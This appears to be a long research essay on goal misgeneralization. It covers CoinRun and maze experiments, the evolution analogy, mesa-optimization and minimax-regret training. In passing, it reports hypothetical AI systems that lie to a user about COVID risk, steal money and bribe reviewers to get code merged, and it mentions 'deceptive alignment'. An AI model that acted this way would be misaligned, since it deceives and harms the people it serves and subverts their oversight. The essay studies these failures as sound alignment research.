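The agent reaches the right-hand end in levels it has never seen, getting past enemies and obstacles on the way. When someone varies their movements to bring about the same outcome, we usually take this as evidence that they want it. Supposing that the agent wants to reach the end also makes it easy to predict. We have to add a false belief or a hidden fault to explain its behavior if we suppose that it wants the coin, but not if we suppose that it wants to reach the end.

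This is a good argument for expecting the agent to go to the end, but a weaker one for saying that it *wants* to be there. The obstacles also stood between the character and the coin in training, so the agent's skill at getting past them is not evidence that it wants the end rather than the coin. The agent also varied its movements only within limits, since it always had to keep going right. In levels where the character could pass through the end wall, Langosco and colleagues found that it ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the agent has a proxy goal, it seems to be moving right, which it can never finish doing and which looks more like a habit than a desire.

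An agent that pursues a proxy can also be operating outside Normal conditions. Suppose training produced a real desire to reach the right-hand end of a level, and this desire combined with different beliefs in different levels. Training would have kept the desire because coins were at the end. An agent that reached the end and found no coin would still have got what it wanted, like someone who eats food they can't digest.

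### Telling the descriptions apart

Researchers could distinguish some of the descriptions by changing what the agent knows, what stands in its way or what it can learn. Suppose that the agent is able to learn from what it observes, even without reward. We should then expect roughly the following:

| The agent | When it learns where the coin is | When a barrier blocks the direct way to the end | After exploring levels with scattered coins but no reward |
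|---|---|---|---|
| wants the coin but has a false belief | Turns towards the coin | Looks for a way round while it still believes that the coin is there | Looks for coins in other places |
| wants the coin but has faulty steering | Keeps running right | Gets stuck | Keeps running right |
| has only a habit from training | Keeps running right | Gets stuck, unless it learned such detours in training | Keeps running right |
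| wants to reach the end | Goes to the end | Finds a way round, even if this takes it past the coin | Goes to the end |

The faulty agent and the agent with only a habit behave the same way. To distinguish them, researchers would have to look inside the network for a state that represents the coin as a target but fails to influence the steering. If there is one, repairing the connection should be enough to send the character to the coin.

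An agent may also ignore a correction because of another false belief. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it could follow a partner that always took the right order. When it was paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following, although it could observe its negative rewards. This suggests that it wanted to follow its partner, but it might instead have wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and trusted the partner too much, since no partner had ever been wrong. The agent could remember an order after its partner left, so a better test would be to let it learn the right order from a good partner and then replace that partner with a bad one. If the agent left the bad partner and followed the order it remembered, it probably wanted to visit the spheres in the right order.

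To test whether the agent wants to reach the end, a barrier should block the way there but leave the coin within reach. If the agent got around the barrier by first going left, away from the end and past the coin, that would be much better evidence than getting past the usual obstacles, which it had to do in training whatever its goal was. In one situation reported in *CoinRun*, the standard agent stays stuck, while a differently trained agent goes back for the coin. The standard agent's behavior fits a habit or faulty steering better than a flexible desire for either the coin or the end.

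Further training with reward is of limited use for finding out why an agent pursues a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if engineers can tune it to perform well quickly, compared with training from scratch. A CoinRun agent that soon learned to collect scattered coins would pass this test, but the new training might have corrected a belief, repaired a mechanism or replaced a goal. Letting the agent explore without reward is more informative, because we would normally expect new information to change its beliefs but not to give it a new basic desire. Researchers can't use this second test on the original CoinRun agent, because it has no memory and its weights are frozen.

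### Information, repair or different training

If the agent wants the coin but has a false belief about where it is, a sensor that locates coins, or a message the agent can understand, should be enough to fix the problem. If its steering is faulty, the engineers need to repair the steering, and telling the agent where the coin is would not help. If it has the wrong goal, they need to change its training, for example by scattering the coins so that reaching the end of the level no longer earns the reward. If it has only a habit, they can also change its training, or use it only in levels where the habit still works.

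Misdiagnosing why an agent fails can lead to a fix that makes its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models. Its transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the previous state and action, and its reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in each state. Improving the transition model would probably make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward model was systematically biased, the agent would then pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the game with the spheres, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random because it was good at following a bad partner.

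*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the imaginary example of an AI system that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with her friends, usually at restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer a video call, but it books a restaurant anyway and tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Because the system has no false belief about what Alice wants, telling it again wouldn't change what it does.

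If an agent does better with help, that may not show what was wrong. Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for its next move, and this improved its results. But the helper's move replaced the agent's own, so the results would have improved whether the agent lacked information, had a fault or wanted something else. The agent asked for help most often at the right-hand wall. The researchers suggest it may have realized there was no coin there. It may also have just been in an unfamiliar situation, since in training the level had always ended when it touched the coin beside the wall.

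### What "goal misgeneralization" presupposes

The term "goal misgeneralization" suggests that the agent has learned the wrong goal, and some definitions assume this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines it as learning a goal that seems correct in training but turns out to be wrong in deployment, and adds that the CoinRun agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level. On this definition, an agent that wanted the coin but went to the end of the level because of a false belief would not be an example.

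Langosco and colleagues' wording is more cautious than their formula, since an agent can *appear* to optimize a different reward because of a false belief or a fault. The formula has no variable for the agent's beliefs, so it would tend to classify an agent that wanted the coin, but wrongly thought it was at the end, as pursuing the end. They also say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function. A belief about where the coin is now fits neither category, since someone can know how the game works and what it rewards without knowing where the coin is.

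*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the most neutral definition, because it refers only to a model's capabilities and behaviour. An agent that wanted the coin could meet it if the agent had a false belief or faulty steering that engineers could quickly fix. An agent with only a habit could meet it too. Researchers can therefore use the definition before they know which of these descriptions fits the agent.

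Conclusions about danger require more information, and Ngo and colleagues introduce a separate notion for this, planning towards internally represented goals. A system does this if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical example, a programming AI that wants people to click "merge" on its code. At first it gets clicks by writing useful code, but when it becomes more capable, it steals money and bribes people to click. Suppose instead that it had wanted to write useful code and had wrongly believed that every click showed its code was useful. Once it understood why people clicked, it would have had no reason to bribe them.

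## Do human desires show that selection yields the wrong goals?

Humans have desires, and natural selection helped to produce them. By contrast, it is uncertain whether the CoinRun agent wants anything, and the programming AI that bribes people to click "merge" is imaginary. People who expect AI systems to acquire unintended goals therefore often point to human evolution, the only process we know of that has produced general intelligence.

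### The argument from evolution

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, its success in spreading copies of its genes, through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. According to the argument, evolution selected our ancestors for fitness, but people want sex, food and status, and many use contraception. Training an AI system for one outcome may similarly produce a system that wants something else.

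Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put this in terms of optimization. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective that it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is what they call a base optimizer. It searches for weights that score well on a base objective, such as expected reward. If the resulting network also searches, for example by planning, it is a mesa-optimizer with a mesa-objective of its own. On the simplifying assumption that the network acts optimally by that objective,

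θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ* is the set of weights that training selects, π_θ is the policy that a network with weights θ carries out, and "argmax" means the value that maximizes the expression after it. The base objective scores only the policy, so any mesa-objective that leads to the right policy in training does equally well.

In the evolutionary example, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants carry out routines that selection has favoured, but people make plans, so they can do new things, some of which are bad for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues mention deciding not to have children as a possible example. They rely little on the comparison, saying in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny, although they think it is to some extent a proof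 that such cases exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Summarizing it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that enjoying sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what we pursued and what had helped us became a large one. *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the book's online supplement, answers the objection in its title. It argues that we care about our families, and perhaps about passing on some of our traits, but not about genes as such, and that whenever a technology has offered more of what we like, such as sex without reproduction, humanity has accepted it. The page predicts that an AI that cared about friendliness as we care about fitness would eventually invent something that did to friendliness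 what birth control does to fitness.

This prediction goes well beyond the observation that people use birth control, and Soares (2022) distinguishes the two in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. As an example, he imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job for your fitness more efficiently, with compensation if the loss would make you less attractive to mates. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would not, and presumably few people would. His more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that ours include fitness.

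### What the desire for sex is for

Teleosemantics might seem to count against even the uncontroversial claim. If selection favoured the desire for sex because sex led to offspring, perhaps the desire is really for offspring. People who used contraception would then be frustrating their own desire, and evolution would have given them the goal it selected for.

Papineau rejects this conclusion in *Is Representation Rife?* He accepts that the desire for sex has the functions of leading to sex, to conception and to healthy offspring, since sex that never had the later effects would have brought no selective advantage. But he uses Neander's test to decide which of these effects the desire is for. If sex doesn't lead to conception, the desire may have worked properly while the reproductive organs failed to produce normal gametes. Only a lack of sex counts as a failure of the desire, so he concludes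 that the desire is for sex.

As with hunger and digestion, this answer depends on leaving out the larger system the desire belongs to. Papineau admits that, relative to a system that produces children, a person's beliefs about possible sexual partners would represent possible co-conceivers. "What we really want is babies" would then be true relative to that system.

Papineau also asks why natural selection didn't give us a single desire for reproductive success and leave us to work out how to achieve it. He answers that the best means are often hard to work out, and most of our ancestors could not have done it. Food, warmth and sex went together with reproductive success reasonably well, and our ancestors could find effective ways of getting them. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, he describes giving creatures several such desires as one design option among several. Other options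 include insects, which have fixed routines and hardly adjust them to new information, and imaginary super-brains, which would aim directly at leaving genes behind.

Hubinger and colleagues explain our nearer goals in much the same way. They describe the choice of a proxy as pre-computation. The base optimizer decides in advance which outcomes are worth pursuing, so the agent can use its limited computing power to plan how to achieve them. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realize that stubbing its toe would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no evidence that DNA existed, so to pursue that goal they would have needed an inborn model of it. A goal such as avoiding pain is much simpler to specify, because pain is directly related to sensory input.

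If this explanation is right, we should expect nearer goals when the proxy reliably leads to whatever selection favours and it is hard for an agent to work out the connection itself. CoinRun's training levels met the first condition perfectly. The second is less likely to hold for a language model, because it is trained on a great deal of text about what its designers want and how they grade its answers, whereas early humans could not read about genes. The human case is therefore poor evidence that such a model could not represent what training selects for.

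Representing an objective is different from wanting it. Many biologists, for example, understand fitness but do not try to maximize their own. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a case in which a system models the base objective but pursues it only as a means to something else.

### Contraception as a test case

Suppose a couple have sex using a condom. On Papineau's view, this satisfies their desire for sex, but the desire does not perform its further function of leading to offspring. Conversely, a couple who have a child by in vitro fertilization produce offspring without sex, and the child's arrival does not satisfy a desire for sex.

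Whether the first couple's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Their behaviour seems to fit Langosco and colleagues' definition if we treat fitness as the training reward. But Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition refers to an intended goal. Nobody intended people to have children in the way that the designers of CoinRun intended their agent to get coins, so to apply this definition we have to pretend that natural selection is a designer.

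The couple have satisfied their own desires, which are presumably to have sex and to avoid a pregnancy. They have no false belief about what they are doing, unlike an agent that runs past a coin because it thinks the coin is elsewhere. Nothing in them is broken either. The condom removes one of the Normal conditions for sex to lead to conception, much as being under water removes one of the conditions for lungs to supply oxygen.

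So the couple's behaviour satisfies the desire but doesn't perform the desire's further function, and these descriptions don't conflict. To call the behaviour misgeneralization, we have to compare it with an objective, and for people we have to choose that objective ourselves. The case shows that a desire's content can leave out the further effect that explains why selection favoured the desire, but it doesn't show that the desire is mistaken.

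Contraception is a clearer example than junk food. A biscuit supplies energy, so it would satisfy a desire for energy-rich food as well as a desire for sweetness. An artificially sweetened drink would satisfy only the desire for sweetness, but we would then have to decide whether the drinker wanted sweetness and got it or wanted energy and was fooled, like a frog that snaps at a pellet. A couple using contraception know that they are preventing conception, and they still want sex.

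Kaj Sotala nevertheless thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with evolution. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he points out that people limited the size of their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by infanticide. He cites a study of the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that people have probably always known about herbal methods. The desire for sex was also never enough to produce descendants, since infants die without care. Sotala distinguishes the desire for sex from the desire to have children and the desire to care for them, and thinks we evolved to weigh these desires differently in different circumstances. Foragers, who have to carry their small children, tend to want fewer children than farmers,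 who can put theirs to work.

If Sotala is right, a couple who put off having a child may be doing just what selection favoured. This weakens the popular story that sex reliably produced children before the pill. It doesn't affect Papineau's account of the desire for sex, which never depended on that story. Papineau says that not all sex leads to reproduction, and that some sex can't.

A desire for children comes much closer to fitness than a desire for sex, and Sotala emphasizes how common it is. In a 2022 study he cites, only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. A commenter, leogao, replied that our desires nonetheless lead to fewer children than they once did. Sotala accepts that many populations now have birth rates below replacement level, but he gives this less weight because the change is recent and most people still want children. Soares would answer that wanting children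 is still not wanting fitness. He doubts that parents would stop loving their children, or think that almost everything of value had been lost, if the children somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala also objects to the claim that evolution selected us for fitness in the first place. He imagines breeding moths for light colour, with a single gene that has a light variant and a dark one. He starts with 100 moths:

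| Moths | Number | Share he allows to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two light variants | 36 | 100% |
| One of each | 48 | 75% |
| Two dark variants | 16 | 50% |

If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Sotala was breeding the moths for lightness, and it would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness. The difference in fitness measures how strongly he favoured lightness. The calculation would be the same if birds had done the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and likewise argues that, on each of them, we can understand fitness as a measure of the intensity of selection.

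In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and light ones did better again when the air became cleaner. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, they spread at first, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and produce less fruit. Sotala concludes that evolution selected people for particular traits, such as caring about their offspring, and that we still have these traits. Training an AI to care about human values would resemble selecting people to care about their offspring, so the AI might keep caring about human values as it became more capable.

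Leogao replied that the two kinds of moth selection differ causally. When a breeder selects for a colour, that colour increases fitness because the breeder chose it. In the wild, dark moths spread because being dark helped them survive and reproduce. Colour was a means, so survival and reproduction are better candidates for what selection favoured. This seems right, but like the asymmetry between running right and touching the coin, it gives the causal order of the effects without determining which one is the goal.

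Another problem with Sotala's conclusion is that if we infer what selection favoured from the desires people ended up with, we should expect people to still have those desires. The CoinRun agent would pass the same test, because training favoured running right and the agent still runs right when the coin is somewhere else. This kind of robustness doesn't show that an agent will pursue the intended goal, which in this case was getting the coin.

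We also have to decide what fitness corresponds to in an AI system. If it corresponds to reward, as Sotala's description of it as a measure suggests, then people's indifference to fitness is evidence that trained agents need not want reward. Alex Turner used it this way to argue that trained agents don't aim at reward. An agent that wanted the coin and didn't care about reward would fit this version of the comparison, yet it would have the goal its designers intended. The comparison is a warning only if fitness corresponds to the outcome that the designers want.

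Evolution doesn't want any outcome. Soares agrees, so he thinks it is pointless to ask whether evolution "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genomes. He does not find this reassuring. We wouldn't care about evolution's wishes even if it had any, and an AI might likewise find our wishes too incoherent to count as clear goals, and not care about them anyway. Soares is right that an agent's origin gives it no motive to serve whatever produced it. But the lack of a designer does affect whether an agent's goals can be called wrong. Human desires can't be wrong by evolution's standards, because it has none, but an AI system's goals can be wrong by the standards of the people who built it.

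### Genomes, brains and networks

Langosco and colleagues trained a network and then put the same network into new levels. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that nothing like this happened to people. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.) Natural selection shaped the genome, which sets up a brain and its ways of learning, and each brain then learns for itself. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or more than a billion in a 20-year generation, all before selection changes the genome again.

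Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern people as the products of separate training runs that used the same kind of learner in different surroundings. In his view, reward signals and prediction errors together train the brain, and neither measures fitness. He thinks it is easy to predict that such a process would produce people who don't value fitness, and that we can learn nothing from this about how a trained network will behave in deployment.

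This objection works best for desires that people acquire during their lives. If someone comes to want to play the piano because playing has been rewarding, the desire's function comes at least partly from those rewards. To check whether the desire matches what selected it, we should therefore compare it with those rewards, not with fitness.

The objection is weaker for desires that need little learning. An adult forager who had never tasted a biscuit might move to a city and eat a whole packet on the first day. The forager would be one trained system in new surroundings, like the CoinRun agent, and we would not need a second training run to explain the behaviour. Yudkowsky describes such an adaptation in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, where he says our taste buds are fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit.

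Pope's two levels of training also suggest a different use for the comparison. Evolution selected a way of learning, which then produced unexpected desires when the surroundings changed. The same could happen with any AI systems that keep learning after deployment, although CoinRun illustrates a different problem.

Pope also points out that evolution doesn't intervene when an individual is learning something that won't help its fitness. Developers can test a network during training, look inside it and change the reward. After a single bad run, the designers of CoinRun could have started scattering the coins. This makes AI training a more hopeful case than evolution. But it helps only if developers find the problem in time, and nothing the agent did on CoinRun's training levels would have revealed it.

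Pope goes further and says that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sudden progress, and it doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution at all when we forecast how fast AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, but anyone who argues from a past case still has to say which mechanism the two cases share. For goals, the best candidate is the one in Hubinger and colleagues' formula. Natural selection favoured desires for what they led people to do, and training favours a network's internal states for what they lead the network to do, in both cases regardless of what the desire is for. The differences Pope points out affect how far the resulting goals are likely to stray and how easily someone could correct them, but they don't remove this similarity.

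### The weak conclusion and the strong one

In his exchange with leogao, Sotala separates two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, which is that once a desire exists, the purpose it was created for has no further influence on it. If circumstances change enough, the desire's effects may no longer serve that purpose. The strong version is that human evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart unrecognizably from its intended goal. Sotala rejects this because people still mostly act on the desires their ancestors had.

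The weak version is enough to refute the view that selecting for an outcome guarantees a desire for that outcome. Teleosemantics supports the weak version, since a desire for sex can have evolved because it led to offspring without being a desire for offspring. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that humanity is doing astonishingly well by natural selection's standards, but this is compatible with the weak version, because a species can spread across the planet even if its members care very little about spreading their genes.

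Evolution gives much weaker support to the strong version. Soares's case for that version relies on a separate argument, that the best ways of achieving two similar goals may differ greatly when an agent is powerful enough to go to extremes. That argument, if sound, would apply to AI systems even if people had turned out to be devoted to their genes. Contraception doesn't support it, because the couple's behaviour shows only that two outcomes have separated, not how much harm a more powerful agent would do by pursuing one of them.

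Sotala suggests that an AI trained only for human values might keep its goal more reliably than people do, because it would have no competing desires. This assumes that training would produce a desire for human values rather than for something that accompanied them, such as the approval of the people who grade its answers.

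## What do experiments show about the goals that agents learn?

Researchers can retrain an agent repeatedly and choose which features of its environment accompany the reward, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution in different surroundings. Several groups have run such experiments on agents in simple games.

The results of these experiments can be hard to interpret. Suppose a woman's village has only one café, so it is both the nearest and the cheapest. She moves to a city and walks past three expensive cafés to reach a cheap one. Perhaps she cared about price all along, or perhaps she had no preference between price and distance until she had to choose. The same question arises when an experiment separates two outcomes that coincided in an agent's training. An agent whose weights are frozen can't form a new preference during the test, because its weights already determine how it will respond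 to any level. But training may not have preserved those weights because they produce that response. A feature of the network that never affected the reward can still determine what the agent does in a level unlike any in training.

### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

After the basic CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often an agent ran past a displaced coin to the end of the level, and larger shares reduced it further. These agents were trained differently from the original one, so we can't infer from their success what the original agent wanted.

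The researchers also used a maze game in which a mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze. But until the region was quite large, agents still used location as a guide, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

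In another maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere, so it could not rely on position. The researchers then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, where it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

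The test may reveal what the network already determinately represented during training. If the network had found its target by colour throughout training, then on Neander's theory it represented yellow things all along. But it might instead have responded to colour and shape together, with colour happening to have more influence once the two were separated. Mazes with only a red line would help to distinguish these possibilities. An agent that had responded only to colour should wander, whereas one that had responded to both features might still head for the line.

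In the game with keys and chests, only opening chests earned reward, and keys were a means to that end. The agent collected keys it didn't need, which delayed opening the last chest and so lowered its discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards. Its training levels had no surplus keys, so nothing there discouraged it from treating keys as worth having for their own sake.

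Different parts of one agent can also favour different proxies. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin did not discernibly change them. When the end wall was permeable, the character always ran through it, but the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the policy moved right. If we count both as parts of the agent, training did not give the agent a single proxy goal.

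*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that acquired an unintended preference although its training contained evidence against it. The agent moved around a grid, earning a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but each could destroy one monster. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200.

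The agent with short training had received points for eating apples but never for shields. It did not ignore apples in the long tests. Its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters. No single satisfaction condition fits this well. It seems better to say that the agent had a drive towards apples and a drive towards shields, and that training had adjusted their relative strength only for situations with monsters.

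### Making rare levels count

A few levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy don't always help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why, starting from a formal definition of such levels. Let V^R(π; θ) be the discounted reward that a policy π can expect in level θ if the reward function is R. Let R be the true goal and R̃ a proxy goal, which is simply another reward function. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

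argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximizes the proxy reward earns a true reward more than C below the best possible. Moving the coin does not always make a CoinRun level distinguishing. If the coin is in a narrow passage on the way to the end, a character heading for the end will touch it anyway.

Now suppose that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, that the rest are non-distinguishing, and that the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most

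(1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

Standard reinforcement learning is meant to maximize expected reward over a fixed mixture of levels, but in practice it stops at a policy that is only close to the best. If it stops within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy. For instance, a training run that got within 0.02 of the best score could end with the policy that missed 20 coins in 1,000 levels. This result shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

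Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for low regret instead. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward that the policy can expect:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary picks the worst mixture of levels, Λ, for that policy:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

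If an agent ran past displaced coins, the adversary would give it only levels with displaced coins. The adversary has to choose levels with high regret rather than low reward. If it looked for low reward, it could choose levels where no agent can get much reward, and the agent would learn little from them.

In principle, this solves the problem of rare levels. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were at the start.

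In practice, the adversary has to find those levels and estimate the regret. One of the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. To estimate regret, each method used either the best reward that the agent had ever achieved in a level or the true maximum, which the researchers calculated with an algorithm that solved the level. They compared these methods with standard training in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10:

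| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which standard training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the true maximum succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried.

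The other methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, even ACCEL failed, unless its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the maximum from the agent's own best result. An agent rarely does well by luck in a level with few chests, so this estimate was unreliable and led the adversary to choose the wrong levels. All these methods also need a reward program that gives the right rewards in unusual levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to make mistakes.

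Training of this kind helps give an agent its goal, but doesn't reveal the goal that the earlier agent had. If the CoinRun agent and its twin, which have identical weights, were each given to an adversary that used that agent's original reward program, the first adversary would find levels with displaced coins and make its agent practise on them. The second would find nothing to correct, because running to the end already earned its agent full reward. After this, there would be good reason to say that the first agent had the coin as its goal, because the new training had repeatedly rewarded it for going to coins away from the end.

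The change from one goal to the other can be gradual. The researchers tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. As they used better methods or more distinguishing levels, the agents reached the cheese in more of its positions. An intermediate agent goes to the cheese in some positions but not others. One could say that it wants cheese but is bad at finding it, or that it wants the corner but is easily distracted. Its success rate alone doesn't favor either description.

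### Training on one goal and then another

Developers usually train language models in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small version of this with agents that had to reach an object in a maze. There were 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained others in mazes with a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

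They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

One might expect an agent to behave erratically in such mazes, especially if it had only ever met one object at a time. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

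P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores can fit an agent's preferences only if they are roughly consistent, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. The preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although the training had not required this.

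The agents' preferences also depended on details of the objects. The agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, whereas the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across all the agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour instead when it chose the yellow gem, so we can't predict which feature an agent will follow just from knowing that one is a colour and the other a shape.

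Early preferences often survived later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and came to value crosses too. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier preference could also prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

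Psychologists know a similar effect in animals as blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this by saying that animals learn only to the extent that an outcome is unexpected. Brown and Young based their own model on the same idea. Its formula for the value of an object is

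v = φ · Sw

Here φ lists the object's colour and shape, w is a set of ten adjustable numbers, and S is a fixed table. The table determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. Training on a goal pushes its value towards a fixed level, 1/τ. If training runs until the value reaches that level, and no other object is present, then

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

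The term 1/τ − v_old is the gap between the value the goal should have and the value it already has. An agent that likes red things already gives some value to a red cross, so the gap is small and the agent learns little about crosses. If all values start at zero and S has the numbers Brown and Young obtained, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond about 29%.

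They tested the predictions on agents that the model was not fitted to by measuring the average difference between the predicted and observed choices, where zero would be a perfect prediction.

| Model | Unseen training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without extra objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
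| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every result equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model performed best in every test, and it predicted the effects of two stages fairly well when fitted to data from only one. It correctly predicted the favourite in about 88% of pairs, but that figure includes the agents used to fit it. Information about the earlier stage clearly improved the predictions, though information about which stage came first added little. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, so the numbers in S may not apply elsewhere.

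*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that presents no experiments of its own, conjectures that training tends to produce the simplest goal that earns the reward. A simple goal constrains fewer of a network's weights, so training can arrive at it in more ways. One commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The blocking effect partly supports the commenter, since the red cross led to different preferences depending on what the agent already valued.

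Blocking also shows one way an ambiguous reward can be resolved. In the second stage, the reward was paired with both redness and the cross shape, and the agent's earlier learning helped determine which of them gained value. Sometimes the later stage revealed an existing preference instead. An agent's reward usually dropped for a while when its goal changed, but in some cases it didn't, because the agent already pursued some feature of the new object.

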